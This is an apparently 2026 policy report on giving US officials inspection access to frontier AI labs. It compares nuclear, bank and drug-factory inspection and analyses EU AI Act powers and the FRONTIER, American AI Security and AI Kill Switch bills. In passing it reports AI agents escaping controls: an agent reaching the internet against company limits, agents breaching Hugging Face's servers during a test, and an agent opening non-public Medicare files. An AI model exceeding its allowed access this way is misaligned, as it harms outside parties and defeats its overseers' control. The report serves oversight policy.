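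Government contracts are a more promising route, because a company can agree in a contract to let inspectors in. Federal contracts often let the government test what it buys and examine cost records. The Pentagon's standard cybersecurity terms go further for contractors that handle certain sensitive information. If hackers break into a relevant system, the contractor must report the breach within 72 hours, preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days, and give investigators access to information or equipment they need.

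An agency could write similar terms for frontier models, such as requiring a lab to report every time an agent escaped its controls and to let federal engineers read the logs. Bullock and colleagues considered it reasonably likely that the government would attach conditions to federal funding for purposes like these. Officials wouldn't need a new statute for each term if they had authority to make the contract and the terms related to it.

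A lab can turn down a government contract that includes inspection rights. Those rights would normally cover only the product or system the government was buying, and commercial software usually comes with less strict terms than a custom-built weapon. The government also gets no access through contracts to a lab it refuses to buy from. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, it put pressure on the company but also made contracts a less useful way to inspect it.

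### How inspectors got into reactors, banks and drug factories

Other industries have inspectors because Congress decided they should. It also required each company in those industries to get a licence or charter, or to register, so the government knows whom to inspect.

| | Nuclear plants | National banks | Drug factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main statute | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | National Bank Act of 1864 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 |
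| What a company needs first | A licence to build and operate a reactor | A federal charter | Registration, and approval for each new drug |
| Who inspects | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Access | Resident inspectors at operating plants, with an employee's freedom to move around | A full examination every 12 to 18 months; examiners work at the largest banks year-round | Visits on a schedule based on risk, often without warning in the United States |
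| Possible result of a refusal | Fines or loss of the licence | Penalties, up to loss of the charter | Prosecution; the law treats the factory's drugs as adulterated |

Nuclear plants offer the closest model for stationing inspectors inside an AI lab. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at the plant every day. They visit the control room, watch staff carry out tests, read the maintenance logs and attend meetings. Commission rules have long required plants to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access" once they have identified themselves and passed the normal security checks. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

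Bank examiners spend more of their time with records. By law they can make a "thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. They might pick a sample of loans, read the files and ask why the bank expects the borrowers to repay. An examiner at an AI lab could do the same with agent transcripts, choosing the sample without the company's help.

Drug factories have the most instructive history, because the FDA's power to inspect them once barely worked. The 1938 act required inspectors to get the owner's permission before entering a factory, but it also made refusing them a crime. Ira Cardiff, who ran an apple-processing company in Yakima, Washington, repeatedly refused. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction in *United States v. Cardiff* (1952) because these conflicting provisions didn't give owners fair warning of what was illegal.

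Congress removed the need for permission the following year. Inspectors now show their credentials, hand over a written notice and go in. In 1962 Congress let them see more records at prescription drug factories and required them to visit every registered factory at least once every two years. It has since replaced that interval with a schedule based on risk.

Disasters prompted much of this oversight. The 1938 act followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and the 1962 changes followed birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide. The nuclear commission began placing resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The AI incidents of 2026 were alarming but caused no comparable harm, which is probably a large part of why Congress hasn't acted.

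### The arguments over inspecting labs

A standing inspector could learn about a problem before anyone outside the lab knew to ask. At OpenAI, an inspector who read every open security alert each month might have connected the warning signs in May 2026 with the incident in July. The inspector might also have missed the connection, as OpenAI's own staff did. But someone who had no launch date to protect and whose only job was to look for such failures would have had a better chance than a busy engineering team.

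The administration objects to inspection mainly because of rivalry with China, but a lab could keep training models while inspectors worked, just as a nuclear plant keeps generating power. China's own 2023 rules on generative AI let officials inspect services offered to the public, and make companies explain their training data and how their algorithms work. Those rules largely aim to control what chatbots say, so they are a poor model for safety, but they weaken the claim that inspection would hurt only American companies.

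Labs also worry about **trade secrets**. An inspector might learn how a company trains its models and then take a job with a rival. Federal employees who reveal trade secrets can already lose their jobs and go to prison, and senior bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they have recently overseen. Congress could apply a similar rule to AI. Copying the protections in drug law would be harder, because that law keeps inspectors away from most research data. An AI inspector would need to see much of that data, since a dangerous model may never leave the research team. Labs have already shown some such material to METR, so they can hardly argue that no outsider should ever see it.

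The danger of **stolen weights** is a stronger objection. A foreign government that copied a frontier model could run it without safeguards, and the federal government has a poor record of protecting its own secrets. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. This is a good reason not to give an agency a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason to keep inspectors out, because they can test a model on the company's own machines and read logs on a monitored laptop. A spy could still bribe or blackmail an inspector, so the government would have to vet inspectors carefully and keep their number small.

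**Lack of expertise** may be the hardest problem in practice. Few people can tell whether a set of training logs is complete, and AI companies pay them far more than the civil service does. An inspector who didn't understand the logs could give the public false confidence. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that recent proposals assume a public body with deep technical and legal skills, when none exists, and they want Congress to create one.

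Money would help, and Congress could raise it by charging AI labs, as nuclear and bank regulators charge the companies they oversee. Section 703 of the Defense Production Act already lets agencies hire people outside the normal civil service system at higher pay, according to Bullock and colleagues. The government wouldn't need many inspectors, since there are few frontier developers. Three people learned a great deal about the Hugging Face breach in six days at OpenAI, though they relied on AI to read most of the transcripts.

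Sceptics can also point out that regular inspection often fails. Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it collapsed in March 2023. They had seen many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time. An AI inspector who could read everything but had no power to order changes might have the same problem. This is an argument for giving inspectors some way to make a lab act on what they find. That would be a bigger step than letting them in, and would meet more resistance.

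Some of that resistance comes from the companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. They also trace the gap to a wider distrust of regulation in Washington since the 1970s, when both parties began to deregulate industries such as airlines and trucking. Congress later passed narrow privacy laws, often in response to a particular scandal, but never created an agency for the technology industry as a whole.

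People who distrust the government have a different worry, that an administration could use inspections to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic's treatment in 2026 makes this more than theoretical. But the administration shut down Anthropic's models without any inspection law. A statute could require a published inspection schedule, limit what inspectors may examine and let labs quickly take objections to a judge. The Fourth Amendment cases would give Congress reason to include most of these safeguards anyway, and a company would have more protection with them than Anthropic had when it received a private letter on a Friday evening.

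## Laws that would grant access: the EU AI Act and the bills in Congress

Congress has not given American officials the power to inspect frontier labs, but the European Union has given its own officials part of that power over the same companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that withholds information or refuses to let officials test a model. Three bills in Congress would give American officials more access. The FRONTIER Act would let officials read the unredacted reports of licensed outside assessors. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA test models before release, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow on-site inspection after a shutdown order. All three were still in committee in early December.

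### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

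| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documents the act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance | Whenever it is assessing compliance, or when its panel of independent experts shows a need |
| 92 | Evaluate a model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" | When the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the expert panel |
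| 93 | Request that a developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a systemic risk requires serious concern arising from an evaluation |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After a deliberate or negligent breach, including a refusal to give information or access |

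Article 91 lets the Commission request a company's records, which could include logs, to check whether it is complying, even without suspecting a violation. No American agency has a comparable power designed for AI. But the company still searches its own files and sends what it finds, as it would for the FTC. The fines are much larger than any in the state laws. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion.

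Article 92 doesn't mention model weights. The Commission could argue that "technical means and tools" include running tests on the weights inside the developer's secure environment. It would have a harder time arguing that the developer must hand over a copy.

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give no right to enter a building. The omission looks deliberate, because the EU's law on large online platforms, passed two years earlier, does let the Commission inspect a company's premises. Article 75 comes closer. It gives the AI Office the powers of a national product-safety authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. Under EU product law, these powers include unannounced visits.

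An inspector using Article 75, however, would be checking compliance with product rules, many of which have little to do with catastrophic risk. EU officials also can't force entry to an office in San Francisco, where more of the relevant engineers work than in Dublin. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments to the act would have made the AI Office the sole enforcer for most of these systems, but it didn't change Articles 91 to 93.

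The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in August and October 2026, soon after its enforcement powers began. Whether a company has to answer such a request depends on its form. A company must answer a formal request under Article 91, which has to state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. The office can also begin with a "structured dialogue", in which it discusses its concerns with the company before demanding anything. If the company gives vague answers in the dialogue, the office has to make a formal request before the company risks a fine for withholding information.

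The office would have difficulty applying the act to the Hugging Face breach. The act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. The office would have a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's 2025 code of practice, under which they report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. By signing, they promised to comply with the act in a particular way, but that doesn't settle whether the act covers an unreleased model.

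### Consent in Britain and a plan in Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023, but no statute lets it demand access to one. It relies on agreements with the labs, which can give it deep access. In 2025 OpenAI gave the institute's testers versions of a model with fewer safeguards and let them read the reasoning of the systems that monitored the model. The testers submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

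The institute has also had to wait for labs to grant it access. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the leading labs agreed to government testing, but five months later Politico reported that several of them had still not given the institute access before a release. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any since.

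In November 2026, Australia announced a plan for an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The regulator will need legislation before it can compel a company to do anything. Australia's privacy commissioner can already demand information about mishandled personal data. But an agent that escapes its limits can be dangerous without touching personal data, and privacy law gives officials little reason to ask about such a case.

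### Three ways into a lab

The three American bills differ in who gets access and what has to happen first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on private assessors, while its *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) mainly covers emergencies. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the third bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November, according to MeriTalk.

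| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Private auditors and assessors; Commerce and Justice can read the assessors' reports and evidence | The NSA | The Department of Homeland Security |
| What they can see | Records, staff and systems | The model, and information about its training, safety tests and release plans | Documents and testimony; premises after a shutdown order |
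| When | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Before release, for 30 days plus a possible 30 more | During an investigation or after an order |
| What a refusal costs | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | Generally, permission to release the model | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order |
| If the government is late | The assessors' work may never begin | The developer may release the model | The company loses its appeal to the department |

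### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a press release from Trahan's office.

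The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place developers in three tiers:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents and publish a report on each new model.
- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
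- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess it continuously.

A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, estimates that about five companies fall into the top tier. Its author had criticised an earlier draft of the bill for using revenue alone, which would have let a lab with rich investors and no customers train frontier models without any obligations under it.

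The annual audit would resemble the one in Illinois, but the auditor would have a clearer right to interview people and examine systems. As in Illinois, the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. Unlike the states, the federal government would set minimum requirements for that framework.

The bill is inconsistent about what officials would receive from the audit. One clause gives the under secretary and the attorney general a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Another requires a developer to send the under secretary the full text of any published document it redacts, including the audit report. A developer would presumably rely on the first clause and the under secretary on the second.

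The verification organization would have a harder job than the auditor. It would have to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Unlike the state laws, this sets a real safety standard, but it could be very difficult to apply. An assessor might have to weigh faster drug research against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, and two competent assessors could disagree about both the benefit and the risk.

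The developer would have to give the organization "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the organization would have to report anything that materially limited its work. The organization would send its reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften them first. By contrast, OpenAI's staff commented on drafts of METR's investigation for three weeks.

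Officials could then ask for the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. If the organization had collected 1,000 agent transcripts, for example, the under secretary could ask to read them. If those weren't enough, the under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, such as to reproduce a finding or follow up on an incident. Officials would not need to suspect a violation. They still could not enter the lab themselves, and they would see only what the assessors had gathered, but they could decide when assessors went in, which no American official can do today.

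A developer that refused the assessors could face fines of up to $1 million a day, but the clause that sets those fines does not list the duty to show officials the unredacted material. A developer that refused the government would apparently risk only a court order to comply. Officials might do better to ask the verification organization for the material, since it could lose its licence if it refused.

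The developer would choose its own verification organization, which might be lenient in order to be hired again. The bill partly addresses this by requiring officials to revoke the licence of an organization that assessed models without achieving acceptable protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give the organization a strong reason to document problems. But the bill would also protect it from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

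### If Commerce misses its deadlines

The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would not have to hire a verification organization until a year after the under secretary first licensed one with room for clients, so the requirement would never take effect if Commerce never issued a licence. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first such organization were licensed on 1 December, developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until mid-2029.

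The annual audits would avoid this problem, because they would start a year after the bill became law even if the under secretary had not finished the rules.

Delay would help the company in an emergency too. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order could last no more than 45 days. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show the evidence, bear the burden of proof and decide within 30 days. The secretary could not make the order final before that decision, so if it came late, the provisional order could expire and the company could resume the suspended activity. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

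These rules would have given Anthropic much more protection than it had in June, when Commerce gave it 90 minutes and no written evidence. The bill would also forbid every federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model by any other route because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future secretary could try to avoid the rules by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter relied on fears about foreign military intelligence, which the bill might still permit as a reason.

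### A test before release and a switch for emergencies

Trump's June order created a voluntary 30-day window for testing. The American AI Security Act would make testing compulsory for the models it covers. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. Gottheimer says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

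If the government did not finish its review in time, the developer could go ahead. This would prevent an agency from delaying a launch by doing nothing. But an understaffed NSA could also let a dangerous model through by being slow, so Congress would have to fund the testers properly for the bill to work.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most expensive AI systems. "It is imperative that these AI systems have kill switches", Lieu said in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

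Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Homeland Security, working through CISA, could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data a system records about its own operation) and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then have to verify compliance "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review".

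Those words make it the only one of the three bills to mention sending federal officials into a lab. The officials could enter only after an order, and only to check that the company had carried it out. If the company refused to let them in, they would probably need a warrant, as OSHA did after *Barlow's*. The department could use the bill's subpoena power more broadly, to investigate without issuing a shutdown order.

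A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the order would stay in force while the company went to court. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, the developer benefits if officials are slow. This bill, however, would not require companies to report incidents or maintain a kill switch until Homeland Security wrote a rule. It gives the department 90 days to write one and does not specify what happens if the department takes longer.

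### Would they have covered the Hugging Face breach?

**The FRONTIER Act** would probably have required a report of the attack. Its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, with no exception for tests. Unlike the state laws, it doesn't require that the loss of control cause death or injury. It also expressly covers internal use. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, so the report would have been due by 23 July.

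The more useful report might have come in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed that an agent had reached the internet despite the company's controls. If that counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours, more than a month before the break-in. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that it still had control because it could switch the model off at any time. An assessor with continuing access might have found the warning signs regardless of how OpenAI classified them.

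**The American AI Security Act** would not have covered the internal model unless the rules counted internal use as deployment. The NSA would have examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. But OpenAI ran the July test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, so any safeguards the NSA recommended for the public version might not have been in place.

**The AI Kill Switch Act** is the hardest of the three to apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The breach began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

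Lieu could reply that the test ended once the agents were running commands on another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. He could add that GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale. If officials accepted those arguments, OpenAI would have had to report by 4 August, but officials would still have trouble getting access to the internal model. It would be simpler for Congress to say that the exception ends when an agent leaves the test environment.

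### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

The main dispute about the FRONTIER Act is over its effect on state laws. A federal "floor" sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a "ceiling" stops them from going further.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan released their first attempt, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state AI rules for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court.

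The July bill replaced the freeze with a narrower restriction. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Those three laws already exist, so a state could argue that its obligations are not "new."

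States would keep much of their authority even if courts read the clause broadly. They could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI, so the consumer protection suits against OpenAI should be able to continue. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal incident reports and sue over violations of the federal law, although a suit by the US attorney general would put theirs on hold.

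Timing is a more serious problem. The ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, but most of the federal duties would start later. In the example above, Illinois would lose its audit requirement in March 2027, before it took effect. The federal framework and audit would not be due until March 2028, a year after the bill became law. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by Miles Brundage, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but said state laws should stay in force until their replacements are ready.

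Industry prefers one national rule. Matt Schruers' trade group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about three laws that apply to a handful of very large companies. Schruers made the case more modestly in December, when he told a panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonised national approach, as Keith reports.

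Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered on the same panel that Congress could achieve consistency by matching the strongest state protections. Companies would then have one demanding standard, and courts could settle any direct conflicts under ordinary rules.

Doug Fiefia's experience in Utah shows why some Republicans also distrust a federal ceiling on state AI rules. His bill would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop Utah from passing the core of that bill, but it would set federal rules instead, which the White House did not offer Fiefia.

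On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version in which the clause would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. According to Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

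*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that if federal law sets only a floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. This is easy if a state requires incident reports within 48 hours and federal law allows 72. It is harder if the state's 48-hour deadline applies only when someone has been hurt, while the federal 72-hour deadline also covers harmless escapes. A company could spend years in court over that question.

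### Prospects in the new Congress

Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress and has to be introduced again. Lieu wanted the AI Kill Switch Act passed before then. If that fails, he will be better placed to press for it in January, when he becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and has said he would reject one that prevents states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

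Democrats have other proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public from AI risks. Senator Mark Warner wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, is joining the House and favours independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them.

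Passing any of these bills will take Republican votes. Democrats will have 56 senators and need 60 to overcome a filibuster. Trump could veto a bill that passes, and an override would take the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. The FRONTIER Act started with three sponsors from each party and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, so some Republicans are willing to regulate frontier labs.

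AI companies' support may depend on whether the federal law overrides state laws. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which industry also wants. Companies would have a reason to accept audits and incident reports if the law stopped states from setting stricter rules. But many Democrats will vote only for a law that lets states go further, which would add federal duties without protecting companies from stricter state rules. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the start of December.
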